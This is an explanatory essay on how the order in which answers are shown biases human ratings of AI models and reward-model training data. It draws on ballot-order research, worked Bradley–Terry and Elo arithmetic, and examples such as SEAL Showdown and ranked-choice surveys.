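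If many raters become tired or distressed under the same working conditions, their judgments may shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such shifts in the data used to train reward models. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a rater prefers a certain answer under normal conditions, *f* the share of judgments made under strain, and δ the change that strain causes in that chance. The chance across all judgments is then:

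$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one of their examples, strain affects 20 percent of judgments and raises the chance of preferring a particular answer by 15 percentage points in those judgments, so the overall chance rises by three points. If the overall chance started at 50 percent, a reward model fitted to the votes would score that answer higher by about the equivalent of a 21-point lead on the rating scale introduced earlier. Training a chatbot against the reward model could then make such answers more common.

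Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it would add less information than it seems to. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed raters' preferences, and the shift they have in mind is toward comforting answers rather than toward one side of the screen.

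Their formula can describe tired raters who favor the left. That preference helps a model that usually appears on the left, but if each model appears there half the time, the extra votes go to both. Raters who tire and read only the opening lines could bias the results even then, because they would favor answers that start well on either side.

### What do raters think the order means?

Some users believe the best answer comes first. Two of 20 programmers in *Grounded Copilot* treated the code assistant's suggestions this way. The researchers call this anchoring, a tendency to give too much weight to the first thing one sees.

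With so few participants and no randomization of order, the observations show that the belief exists but not how common it is or how many choices it changes. The belief is reasonable, since search engines are designed to put the best results first. Users may bring the same expectation to a site that orders its answers by chance.

Telling raters that the order of the answers is random should help those who treat order as a sign of quality. It would do little for people who click out of habit, stop at the first acceptable answer or prefer the easier key. Researchers could test this by showing the notice to a random half of raters and comparing the position effect between the halves. A smaller effect among those who saw the notice would suggest that beliefs about order were partly responsible. No such test appears to exist for AI outputs, but a notice is easy to add and gives raters accurate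 information.

### How far does the ballot analogy hold?

Elections help predict when order might sway raters, but not how much. The analogy holds best for people who have no clear preference or stop before considering every option. It fails when it treats an unnamed answer like an unknown candidate. Participants in de Langis and colleagues' study saw no names or labels and often disagreed, yet order had at most a small average effect, probably because they could read what they were choosing between.

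| Part of the analogy | Evidence from raters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People with no clear preference rely more on order | The HelpSteer2-Preference pattern fits, but model quality may explain it | Plausible, not shown |
| Some people stop at the first acceptable option | Copilot Arena votes fit this; readers of short answers usually looked at both | Holds in some settings |
| People can avoid a choice they have no view on | Many use tie options, but a tie affects ratings and a blank vote does not affect shares | Holds in part |
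| Without labels, people have little to go on | Raters can read both answers in full | Fails |
| Order matters more when names are side by side | The effect was small side by side and very large with one suggestion above the other, but the keys differed | Doubtful |
| Some people think order carries meaning | A few programmers did | Holds, but the effect on votes is unknown |
| Better-informed people rely less on order | No direct test | Untested |
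| Less educated people rely more on order | Experts and lay raters judge differently, but no comparison of position effects | Untested |
| Tired people rely more on order | Quality sometimes falls over time, but no measure of position effects | Untested |

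## What does randomizing or rotating the order fix, and what does it leave?

Randomizing or rotating the order prevents any one option from getting all the benefit of a good position, but position still sways people. When two AI models each appear on the left half the time, the better model should still come out ahead. If the position effect is small, the measured gap between them will be nearly right. A strong position effect makes good and bad models look alike even when each appears equally often in each position. Shuffling also can't remove an advantage that an answer keeps on either side.

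### How ballots share out the top position

The simplest remedy is a single lottery, in which officials draw one order at random and use it for every voter. Each candidate has an equal chance of being listed first, but whoever is drawn first still gets the whole advantage. California's local elections work this way, which allowed Meredith and Salant to measure how many extra elections candidates won because they were listed first.

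Some lotteries don't give candidates equal chances of being listed first. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, describes a method that draws only the letter at which the alphabet starts. In its example, the candidates are Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. Tawa comes first if the letter is any of the eight from M to T, a 31 percent chance. Williams comes first only if it is U, V or W, a 12 percent chance. North Carolina also draws whether the alphabet runs backward. If both directions are equally likely, the five candidates' chances range only from 17 to 25 percent.

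For statewide offices, California combines its alphabet lottery with rotation. Officials put the letters in identical capsules, shake them in a container and draw them one by one in public. This alphabet sets the order of candidates in the first of the 80 assembly districts, and the top name moves to the bottom in each later district. Ho and Imai checked 23 of these alphabets for signs of manipulation and found none.

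Rotating the order across 80 districts works well with five candidates, because each comes first in 16 districts. It worked badly in the 2003 election to replace Governor Gray Davis, which had 135 candidates, so at least 55 of them never came first in any district. Even with few candidates, the balance is only approximate, because districts differ in how many people vote and which party they favor. Rotating by precinct, as Ohio and New York City did in the elections described earlier, divides voters into much smaller groups, so one unusual group matters less.

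Both kinds of rotation keep almost the same names next to each other. Minor candidates listed next to a major one gain votes by mistake. Shue and Luttmer found that this nearly doubled these candidates' vote shares in the 2003 election, and that the mistakes made up at least 0.25 percent of all votes. Rotation doesn't prevent them, since a major candidate always has neighbors. Better equipment and layout can help. Punch cards produced about twice as many of these mistakes as optical scanners and touch screens.

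The Australian state of Tasmania varies the order from one ballot paper to the next. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, explains the method, which the state adopted in 1979 and named after the politician Neil Robson. In its original form, a column of five candidates had five versions:

| Position | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
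| 1 | A | C | E | D | B |
| 2 | B | A | C | E | D |
| 3 | C | E | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | B | A | C | E |
| 5 | E | D | B | A | C |

Each candidate appears once in every position across the ballot versions. Printers also collate the ballots so that consecutive voters at a polling place get different versions, whereas under district rotation they all see the same order.

The five versions have a weakness that appears after the first choice. Tasmanians rank the candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, that candidate's ballots pass to the voters' next choices. Some people simply number the column from top to bottom. If B is eliminated, the top-to-bottom ballots from Version 5 go to D, who already has those from Version 4. D then has such ballots from two versions, while the other remaining candidates have them from one each.

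The Australian Capital Territory, which also uses Robson rotation, found that voters had numbered candidates from top to bottom on 22.6 percent of a sample of 1998 ballots. Its electoral commission concluded that these votes had helped elect two members. The territory now prints 60 versions of a five-candidate column, according to Elections ACT's *Ballot Papers for the Legislative Assembly*. Dividing top-to-bottom votes equally among the candidates at every stage of the count would take all 120 possible orders. Tasmania, where such votes are less common, now uses twice as many versions as there are candidates, according to the Electoral Council of Australia and New Zealand's *Proportional Representation*. Hawkey had proposed such a doubling, pairing each version with one that keeps the same top name and reverses the rest.

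### Which costs carry over to a screen?

The main drawback of rotating names on paper ballots is complexity. A column of seven candidates has 5,040 possible orders, and Hawkey warns that printing thousands of versions takes longer and makes errors more likely. Even a bundle of 100 ballots needs a balanced mix of versions, or the name order may favor some candidates at one polling place. When columns differ in length, the Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Approval 97(10)* (2022) requires the number of versions to be divisible by every column length, so columns of five, six and seven names would need at least 210 versions.

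A website can randomize the order for each comparison at almost no cost. Rotating names on a ballot makes voters search for the candidate they came to support, which Marcinkiewicz, in *There are costs and benefits to rotating the names of candidates*, considers a more serious problem than the cost of printing. Raters avoid this problem because they aren't looking for a particular name.

Marcinkiewicz also objects that order can be useful information. Polish parties put the candidates they value most in prominent positions, and rotation would take this guidance away from voters who know little about the candidates. A code assistant that lists its best suggestion first gives its users similar guidance. Shuffling the suggestions makes the test fairer, but users who want a quick answer may be worse off.

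### Why one draw is not eighty

Rotation makes the position effect harder to measure. In California, a candidate's place on the ballot in the first district determines that candidate's place in the other 79, so a seven-candidate race has only seven possible sets of districts where a given candidate is listed first. If each district drew its own order, there would be 2⁸⁰ possible sets, or more than a trillion trillion.

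The usual standard errors don't account for this, so their confidence intervals can be too narrow. One alternative is to calculate the result for each possible lottery outcome, assuming position has no effect, and check whether the actual result stands out. But when there are only seven equally likely patterns, even the most extreme has a one-in-seven chance, so no single candidate's result could pass the usual 5 percent test.

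The 2003 election had enough candidates for this method. Ho and Imai, in *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, used it to measure the effect of appearing on the first page of a multipage ballot. They redrew the alphabet 10,000 times by computer and applied the state's real rotation and page layouts each time.

An ordinary regression estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that Arnold Schwarzenegger gained between 1.1 and 9.6 percentage points from appearing on the first page. The interval based on the redrawn alphabets was about five times as wide, running from a loss of 23.7 points to a gain of 19.9. Adjusting for differences between districts narrowed both intervals, but the second remained about four times as wide as the first. Across all 135 candidates, the two methods led to the same conclusion only about 65 percent of the time.

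Ho and Imai consider the problem much milder in ordinary California races, which typically have about five candidates rather than 135. Even in those races, a single random draw can be unlucky, as in the race behind the disputed 9.5-point gain for George W. Bush.

The same problem can arise when companies send comparisons to raters in batches. Suppose a company divides 10,000 comparisons of models A and B into 20 batches of 500. It flips a coin to decide which model is on the left in the first batch, then switches sides with each new batch. Each model appears on the left 5,000 times, but only two arrangements were possible, one for each result of the coin flip.

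If the day shift judges the odd-numbered batches and the night shift the even-numbered ones, the day shift might always see A on the left. A day-shift preference for A's style would then look exactly like a preference for the left, making the estimate of the position effect useless. A's overall rating would change little, since A appears equally often on each side and before each shift.

A separate coin flip for each batch is better, but it still provides only 20 draws. If votes within a batch have a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,000 votes tell us as much about the position effect as about 1,700 independent ones:

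$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 499 \times 0.01} \approx 1{,}670$$

The true standard error would be about 2.4 times the one calculated by treating every vote as independent. The company could avoid this by randomizing the order separately for each comparison. If its software allows only one order per batch, it should use many small batches and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between them.

### The arithmetic for a pair of answers

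To see what balance does to a ranking, let *d* be model A's advantage in quality over model B, and let *b* be the advantage of being on the left. Both are in log odds, the unit of strength in the Bradley–Terry model. If σ stands for the model's curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then:

$$P(A \text{ wins} \mid A \text{ on the left}) = \sigma(d + b)$$

$$P(A \text{ wins} \mid A \text{ on the right}) = \sigma(d - b)$$

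Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3. A wins 66.8 percent of the time on the left and 52.5 percent on the right. If A appears on each side half the time, it wins 59.7 percent overall. An analyst who ignores position would convert this back into a gap of 0.39, very close to the true value of 0.4.

We convert log odds to points on the leaderboard scale introduced earlier, often called Elo points, by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174. The table does this for the same two models. Their true gap is always 0.4, and the table varies only the left side's advantage and how often A appears on the left.

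| Advantage of the left side (*b*) | A's share of appearances on the left | A's win rate | Gap if we ignore position | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 59.9% | 0.40 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 59.7% | 0.39 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 89 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 66.8% | 0.70 | 122 |
| 2 | 50% | 54.2% | 0.17 | 30 |
| 2 | 70% | 69.2% | 0.81 | 141 |

When *b* is 0.3, placing A on the left 70 percent of the time overstates its lead by 19 points. An error that large could change which model ranks first on a real leaderboard. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led the second-placed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, by 19 points.

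The HelpSteer2-Preference data give a rough idea of how much a position effect in paid annotation could change a rating. If position caused all of the second response's extra wins, which remains uncertain, a model always shown second would gain about 23 Elo points over an equally good rival, or about 18 if draws count as half a win for each side.

Balance works less well when *b* is 2. A then wins 91.7 percent of the time on the left and only 16.8 percent on the right, so the side decides most votes. Averaging the two leaves A ahead, but with less than half its true lead. For small differences in quality, the measured gap is approximately:

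$$\text{measured gap} \approx d \times 4\,\sigma(b)\,(1 - \sigma(b))$$

The factor that multiplies *d* is 0.98 when *b* is 0.3 and 0.42 when *b* is 2. In Copilot Arena, where programmers chose the top suggestion 86 percent of the time, the factor would be about 0.48. If the project's ranking has no order term and all its users favored the top suggestion equally strongly, the real gaps between models are about twice as large as they appear. The strongest model should then beat the weakest about 61 percent of the time, rather than the 55 or 56 percent that the published strengths imply.

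Gaps shrink even when raters' opposite habits cancel out in the totals. If half the raters favor the left with a *b* of 2 and the other half favor the right just as strongly, A's measured lead is 0.17 instead of 0.4.

### Coin flips or exact balance?

Simple randomization assigns sides by coin flip in each comparison, while exact counterbalancing puts each model on each side equally often. The choice between them hardly matters when position effects are small. In 100 comparisons, coin flips will usually put A on the left between 40 and 60 times. If A is on the left 60 times and the position effect *b* is 0.3, A's measured lead is about 10 Elo points higher than with an even split. But with 100 votes, chance variation in the votes themselves can move the lead by about 70 points in either direction.

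Exact balance is more useful when position has a strong effect. With a *b* of 2, the standard error of A's win rate over 100 votes is 5.0 percentage points with coin flips and 3.3 with an exact split, because the split fixes how many times A appears on the favored side. With a *b* of 0.3, the difference is negligible: 4.9 points with coin flips and 4.8 or 4.9 with an exact split. The standard formula for a percentage's standard error doesn't reflect this improvement because it ignores the division of votes into two groups, one for each side.

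A strong position effect also increases the number of votes needed to show that A is better. When *b* is 0.3, it takes only about 5 percent more votes than if position had no effect. When *b* is 2, it takes about 5.6 times as many if coin flips decide the order, or 2.4 times as many if each order is used exactly equally often.

Exact balance can also leave errors in the ratings if designers balance only the totals. Suppose A is on the left for every coding prompt and on the right for every essay prompt, with equal numbers of each. A's overall rating will be about right, but if *b* is 0.3, its lead will be 52 points too high on the coding leaderboard and 52 points too low on the essay leaderboard. Designers should balance the sides within each pair of models and each category they plan to report.

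Randomizing the order within small blocks puts models A and B on the left equally often without making the order predictable. In every ten coding comparisons, for example, A could appear on the left in five chosen at random. Strict alternation would let a rater who recognizes A's style guess where it will appear next.

People may also see only part of a dataset, so the balance of the order needs to be checked separately in that part. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence that asks about the behavior of two persuaders, randomized the order in which they appeared, but the correct answer was second in most of the items given to human annotators. The paper acknowledges that the annotators' choices of first or second therefore partly reflect which answers were correct. Rebalancing the order within the human sample would have prevented this.

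### What balance leaves in the data

Balancing the order makes averages fairer, but order still decides some individual votes. In the example where *d* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3, A's chance of winning is about 14 percentage points higher when it is on the left than on the right. If being on the left never loses an answer a vote, order decides about 14 in every 100 comparisons. These votes go to whichever answer the site placed on the left, so half go to A and half to B. If *b* is 2 instead, order decides about 75 in 100.

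These votes can become training labels for a reward model. The model's input normally doesn't include where the rater saw each answer, so it can't learn to favor answers shown on the left. With randomized sides, votes decided by order mostly act as noise and make the differences between answers look smaller. This noise may be hard to average out when raters judge each pair only once, because the model then has to rely on votes about similar pairs.

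Order does more harm when it is linked to a feature of the text. Suppose raters have no preference for length, but the longer answer appears on the left in 70 percent of pairs. If *b* is 0.3, longer answers will win about 53 percent of the time. A reward model could learn that length is worth about 21 Elo points, and training a chatbot against it would then encourage needlessly long answers. Randomizing sides for each pair breaks the link between position and length, apart from chance imbalances.

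Votes decided by order also limit how well any method that doesn't know the order can predict human choices. If order decides 14 percent of votes and sides are assigned at random, even a perfect method will get about half of those votes wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed about 93 percent. Wedgwood and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people on about 70 percent of pairs and with each other on about 80 percent. Order effects in the human votes may account for part of that gap, but so could differences in taste or careless voting.

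The benefit of balancing depends on the size of the position effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this with AI judges that scored texts using a rubric. It compared ten judgments with the rubric in a fixed order, ten with random orders and ten with a balanced rotation. Varying the order brought the judges closer to human ratings only when they had a strong position bias. The arithmetic above suggests the same for people, since a balanced order barely changes the results when *b* is small.

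Balancing the order also can't equalize position effects that differ between models. Suppose A gains 0.5 from being on the left because its best points come in the opening lines, while B gains only 0.1. With *d* at 0.4, A's advantage is 0.9 when it is on the left and 0.3 when B is. An even split gives a measured gap of 0.59, which overstates A's lead by about 33 Elo points. Similarly, if first place on a ballot helps incumbents more than other candidates, as Firoozi and Carney found, giving every candidate equal turns at the top still favors incumbents.

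Whether the extra 33 points are an error depends on what the rating should measure. If users will also see answers side by side and skim them, A's strong openings are a real advantage. If they will read one answer at a time, the rating overstates how much they will prefer A.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found an uneven effect of this kind among AI judges. Order decided 72 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written, but only 26 percent of its choices about descriptions by other models. It favored its own descriptions in 83 percent of the cases where both orders gave the same result, but in only 63 percent of all trials. Over all trials, the model therefore seemed to favor its own writing less than other models', although its consistent choices showed almost no difference. This was an extreme case, since across the four judges with suitable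 data, order decided 42 percent of choices about their own texts and 41 percent of choices about others'.

### When an advantage moves with the answer

Randomization works best when an advantage comes from a position on the screen. In Copilot Arena, the top suggestion always has the easier key, so shuffling the suggestions gives every model the same chance of getting both the top position and that key. Shuffling does not remove an advantage in loading speed, which stays with the model wherever its suggestion appears.

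SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, has a more complicated version of this problem. Its voters are contributors to the company's projects who get free access to an app with many AI models. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) explains that the app occasionally asks them to compare two answers while they are using it for their own purposes. They can opt out altogether or skip a comparison, but they decide whether to skip before seeing either answer, so the order can't affect who takes part.

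One answer comes from the in-flow model, which the user was already talking to, and the other from a different model. The app hides the models' names and displays both answers as the models write them. The user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning answer, or from the in-flow model's answer after a tie.

The in-flow model may have an advantage whichever side of the screen it appears on. The user may have picked it because they like its style, and its new answer may fit better with its earlier ones. It could also be at a disadvantage if the user has grown tired of it. Scale AI doesn't report the size or direction of this effect, or whether it assigns the sides at random.

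Randomizing sides would not remove the in-flow advantage. A popular model has more people talking to it at any moment, so it is likely to be in-flow more often. Suppose being in-flow is worth 0.3 and a popular model is in-flow in 70 percent of its comparisons with a rival. By the same arithmetic as before, a true lead of 0.4 would appear as 0.51, even if each model were on the left exactly half the time. Scale AI chooses pairs partly to keep popular models from appearing too often, but this doesn't ensure that each model is in-flow equally often.

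Scale AI tries to account for this by adding two terms to its Bradley–Terry model, a constant for the left side and an indicator for the in-flow answer. It can separate their effects only if the in-flow answer sometimes appears on each side. If that answer were always on the left, a preference for the familiar model would look the same as a preference for the left side.

A single in-flow term also assumes that every model benefits equally from being the in-flow model. If people who choose Claude are more attached to it than people who choose GPT are to GPT, the term corrects for the average attachment, but the difference still affects the ratings. Some of that attachment may reflect real quality, since people tend to stay with a model that works well for them.

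The company also adjusted its leaderboard for loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. The adjustment moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But if the extra time made its answers better, the adjustment may have removed some of the quality that the leaderboard was supposed to measure.

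Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* describes a later check on whether the in-flow setting could explain a surprisingly low rank for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Annotators wrote prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models and judged more than 800 pairs of answers. GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with every model except o4-mini. The in-flow setting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its low rank, but the test doesn't show how much being in-flow helps or hurts a model.

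Scale AI could measure that by randomly assigning the model that starts each conversation. Each model would then be in-flow for similar groups of users, so users' earlier preferences would not determine which model was in-flow. The comparisons would have to come before users could switch models, because otherwise the users who stayed with a model would again be the ones who liked it. Scale AI could also compare two models that have not yet taken part in the conversation. Neither would have the in-flow advantage, although one might still write more like the model the user had been talking to.

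## What changes when people rank or score several outputs?

When people rank three or more outputs, some number the list from top to bottom, as some Australian voters do, or follow another pattern on the page, regardless of content. Shuffling the list stops this habit from favoring any one output, but the habit still makes good and bad outputs look more alike in the results. An answer may also look worse because it is listed right after an excellent one. Raters who score outputs one at a time don't have to choose between two sides of a screen, but they still see the outputs in some sequence.

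### Ranking by shape

Alaska and some American cities use ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. The ballot is a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) reports survey experiments run before three such elections in 2022. In Oakland, 258 people ranked the ten candidates for mayor. In Alaska, 354 people ranked the four candidates for the US House and the four for the Senate. Everyone answered two questions about a race, one that required a full ranking and one that let them leave candidates out. The survey shuffled the candidates' names.

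Atsusaka estimated how each position affected each candidate's average rank and chance of being ranked at all. Of the 264 estimated effects, 240 were not statistically significant, and the other 24 showed almost no consistent pattern. Atsusaka concludes that particular positions hardly influenced respondents.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Oakland's ten candidates and ten positions account for 200 of the 264 effects, and only about 26 people there saw a given candidate in a given position. By a rough calculation, an effect would have reached statistical significance only if the position moved a candidate by more than one full rank or changed the chance of being ranked by almost 20 percentage points. Samples this small would have missed most of the ballot effects described earlier.

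The evidence for pattern ranking is much clearer. If people rank candidates by preference, changing the order of the names changes the pattern their ranks make on the page. Only 3 percent of respondents in the House race and 1.6 percent in the Senate race saw the same order in both questions, so only about that many should have given the same pattern twice, but 31 percent and 37 percent did.

Pattern ranking can itself produce a position effect. Suppose 20 percent of people number four names straight down the page. They give a candidate rank 1 in the first row and an average rank of 3 in the other rows. Across all respondents, being listed first then improves a candidate's average rank by 0.4 places. The Alaska samples were large enough to detect an effect of that size most of the time, though people who number the list from the bottom up would cancel part of the effect.

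Actual voters seem to do this far less often. Alaska rotated the candidates' names across its 40 state house districts, so each of four orders appeared in ten districts. Atsusaka checked whether voters were more likely to submit a given ranking where it matched the order on their ballot. Among voters who ranked all four Senate candidates, the differences for the four orders were 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points.

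Each of these figures estimates the share of voters who number straight down the ballot. There is little reason to expect that share to be five times as high in one group of districts as in another, so political differences between districts probably explain much of the spread. The average of the four is about 1.5 percent. The *Online Appendix for “Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates”* gives averages of about 1.2 percent from the same analysis of the House and governor's races. The survey respondents are more like paid annotators than voters are, because they earned $3 and had nothing at stake in their answers.

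### A test for four outputs

Researchers can look for pattern ranking without knowing which output is best. Four outputs can be shown in 24 different orders. Suppose every rater prefers A to B to C to D. A rater who sees them in the order A, B, C, D writes 1-2-3-4 down the page, one who sees B, A, C, D writes 2-1-3-4, and one who sees D, C, B, A writes 4-3-2-1. If the site draws all 24 orders with equal probability, each sequence of ranks should appear in 1/24 of the rankings, or about 4.2 percent.

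The same holds if raters disagree about the outputs, since the random draw has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. It also holds if every prompt has different outputs, so researchers can pool rankings from thousands of prompts. Pearson's chi-squared test then measures how far the counts depart from an even spread:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{24} \frac{(\text{observed}_r - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

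If order has no effect, each shape should appear about ten times in 240 rankings. Suppose 1-2-3-4 appears 33 times and each of the other 23 shapes appears nine times. The chi-square sum is 23²/10 + 23 × 1²/10, or 55.2. Chance alone produces a value above 35.2 only 5 percent of the time, so this result would be strong evidence that order influenced the rankings.

In Alaska, the test rejected an even spread of rankings for both races and both question types. The two straight-line patterns, 1-2-3-4 and 4-3-2-1, together made up 36 to 43 percent of the rankings, compared with the 8.3 percent expected from an even spread.

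A failed test doesn't prove pattern ranking, because ordinary primacy would also make the shapes uneven. Raters who read everything but slightly favor the first output would produce too many shapes that begin with 1. The repeated question in Alaska helps to rule out primacy as the whole explanation, since a slight preference would seldom reproduce an entire shape. Passing the test doesn't prove careful work either, because raters who click completely at random also produce an even spread.

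The test also needs far more data as lists get longer. Five outputs have 120 possible shapes, and nine have 362,880, which is more than the number of rankings most projects collect. Atsusaka notes that the test becomes difficult beyond five or six items. For longer lists, researchers could count only the straight-down rankings. With seven outputs, 10,000 rankings should include about two of these, so preference could hardly explain 300. Some projects allow ties, as OpenAI did when labelers ranked outputs for InstructGPT. In that case, researchers should compare only rankings with the same pattern of ties.

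### Why shuffling isn't enough

With random orders, people who always write 1-2-3-4 give each output each rank equally often. They no longer help any particular output, but they pull every output's average rank toward the middle. If *s* is the share of such rankings and *J* is the number of outputs, then:

$$\text{observed average rank} = (1 - s) \times \text{average rank from attentive raters} + s \times \frac{J + 1}{2}$$

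Suppose attentive raters give output A an average rank of 1.5 and output D an average of 3.5. If 30 percent of rankings follow a pattern, the observed averages are 1.8 and 3.2. A still ranks ahead, but the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4. In Atsusaka's surveys, this pull toward the middle made popular candidates look less popular than they were and fringe candidates look more popular.

Ranking outputs in a fixed pattern does more damage when developers split rankings into pairs to train a reward model. A careless vote between two outputs adds one unreliable comparison to the data, while a careless ranking of nine outputs adds 36. About half of those will match the rater's real preferences by luck, but the training process can't separate them from the rest.

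Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, propose a way to estimate how many rankings are careless and remove their influence. Just before or after the real question, researchers add an anchor question, which has the same format but a known answer. In their example, people rank a household, a neighborhood, a city or town, and a state from smallest to largest. Careless respondents will still get this right one time in 24 if the order is random. If *c* is the share of correct answers, the share of careless ones is:

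$$s = 1 - \frac{c - 1/J!}{1 - 1/J!}$$

Here *J*! is the number of possible orders, which is 24 for four items. If 71 percent of people answer correctly, *s* is about 30 percent. Researchers can then reverse the earlier formula to get the average rank among attentive raters. For example, an observed average rank of 1.8 becomes (1.8 − 0.3 × 2.5)/0.7, or 1.5.

Atsusaka and Kim also offer a version that adjusts whole rankings instead of averages. In a survey that asked 1,082 Americans to rank four parts of their identity, they estimated that about 30 percent of the answers were careless. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so each ranking would get about 4.2 percent of the careless answers if those were random. If 30 percent of all respondents gave a certain ranking, careless answers account for 0.3 × 4.2, or about 1.25 points of that, and the ranking's share among attentive respondents is (30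 − 1.25)/0.7, or about 41 percent. By the same arithmetic, an observed share of 2 percent falls to about 1 percent. Researchers can weight each response to match the corrected shares and use the weighted data in later analyses.

For AI outputs, an anchor could consist of a correct answer, the same answer with one error, a version with several errors and a reply to a different question. The correction assumes that people are as careless on the real question as on the anchor. That is doubtful when the real outputs are close in quality, because a rater may rank an obvious set properly but answer 1-2-3-4 when the differences are hard to see. The estimate of *s* would then be too low for near-ties, where order probably matters most. If the anchor is too hard, honest mistakes count as carelessness and the correction is too large.

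The appendix to *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences* describes a practice question with four blank lines in place of options, which gave people no basis for a preference. Of the 542 people who ranked the lines, 57.9 percent wrote 1-2-3-4 and only 4.8 percent wrote 4-3-2-1. About 72 percent ranked the top line first. By contrast, in the mock election with six made-up parties described earlier, people who had no basis for choosing avoided both ends of the list. The difference may come from the task, since people choosing one option have no sequence to fill in down the page.

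The layout of the question may also affect how tempting it is to rank outputs in the order they appear. On a grid, raters have to click four times to enter 1-2-3-4, but if they drag outputs into order, they can submit the same ranking by leaving the list as it is. If raters first score each output separately, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT, researchers can check the ranking against the scores. Someone who gives the fourth output the highest score and then ranks the outputs 1-2-3-4 is probably being careless.

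### Five answers in a fixed order

Raters can also score several outputs in a row without ranking them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used this format to study how well AI models do ordinary office and professional work. The researchers recruited Americans with at least six months' experience in an occupation. Each participant read a realistic task from that occupation and scored five models' answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

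The survey showed the five answers in a fixed order until February 4, 2026, and in a random order after that. This produced 12,640 scores with a fixed order and 48,205 with a random one. Mertens and colleagues compared how quickly success declined in each set as tasks took people longer. For each tenfold increase in task time, the log odds of success fell by 0.361 in the fixed-order data and by 0.243 in the random-order data. Between one-hour and ten-hour tasks, the predicted success rate fell from 63 to 54 percent with the fixed order and from 63 to 57 percent with the random order.

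The difference between the slopes is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An order effect is not very likely either, because every participant saw one answer in each of the five positions, whether the order was fixed or random. If people score the fifth answer half a point too low, exactly one answer per task gets that penalty in both sets of data. Even if the penalty is larger for long tasks, it is larger in both sets. Randomization changes which model gets the penalty, which matters a great deal for comparing models but has little effect on a slope that pools them all.

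A fixed order could still change the slope indirectly. For example, if a strong model always came first, later answers might be scored lower by comparison, especially on long tasks. But the two datasets also come from different months, and display order wasn't the only thing that changed. When the researchers published their first results in March 2026, three-quarters of their scores came from the fixed-order period, and white-collar work was overrepresented compared with the occupations they planned to cover. In the later, larger dataset, the slope was −0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs and −0.28 for management, but −0.06 for healthcare practitioners and −0.03 for production jobs. A shift in the mix of occupations could therefore flatten the slope even if display order had no effect.

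Mertens and colleagues tried to adjust the fixed-order scores for position. They fitted a regression to all the scores, with terms for the collection period, for the place of the answer and for the combination of the two. They then describe adding two estimates to each fixed-order score *R*, the overall difference between the periods (β) and the difference associated with the answer's place *k* (γ):

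$$\text{adjusted score} = R + \hat{\beta} + \hat{\gamma}_k$$

The formula as printed appears to be wrong. Suppose answers in fifth place score 0.4 points lower than those in first place when the order is fixed, but only 0.1 lower when it is random. Position then seems to lower an answer's score by 0.1 points, and the other 0.3 probably reflects weaker models in fifth place. A sound adjustment would add 0.1 to the fifth-place scores. In the regression, γ is the difference in the fixed-order data, or −0.4, so the printed formula would widen the gap to 0.8. Reversing the sign would remove the whole gap, including the real difference between the models.

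Turning the adjusted scores back into successes and failures causes another problem, because small downward adjustments can have a large effect while small upward ones have none. The original scores are whole numbers and the threshold for success is 7, so lowering a 7 by 0.1 makes it a failure, but raising a 6 by 0.1 changes nothing.

The adjustment moved the overall slope only from −0.269 to −0.263. Mertens and colleagues' main conclusion, that success declines slowly as tasks get longer, doesn't depend on the adjustment, because the slope is shallow in both periods. The randomized scores alone could give a far better estimate of the position effect. There are about 9,600 for each position, enough to measure the difference in average score between two positions with a standard error of about 0.03 points. To learn what a fixed order does, researchers would have to assign it to a random half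 of participants during the same weeks.

### Which orders to use for a list

Designers have more to balance in a list than in a pair. The simplest scheme is cyclic rotation, which Alaska uses on its ballots. The rotated orders form a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column.

As on ballots, though, cyclic rotation keeps the same neighbors together. A Williams design, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, is a Latin square that avoids this. Each output comes directly after every other output equally often. For outputs A, B, C and D, the two schemes look like this:

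| Rater | Cyclic rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

With cyclic rotation, three of the four raters see B directly after A, and none see C or D directly after A. In the Williams design, each output comes directly after each of the others once across the four raters.

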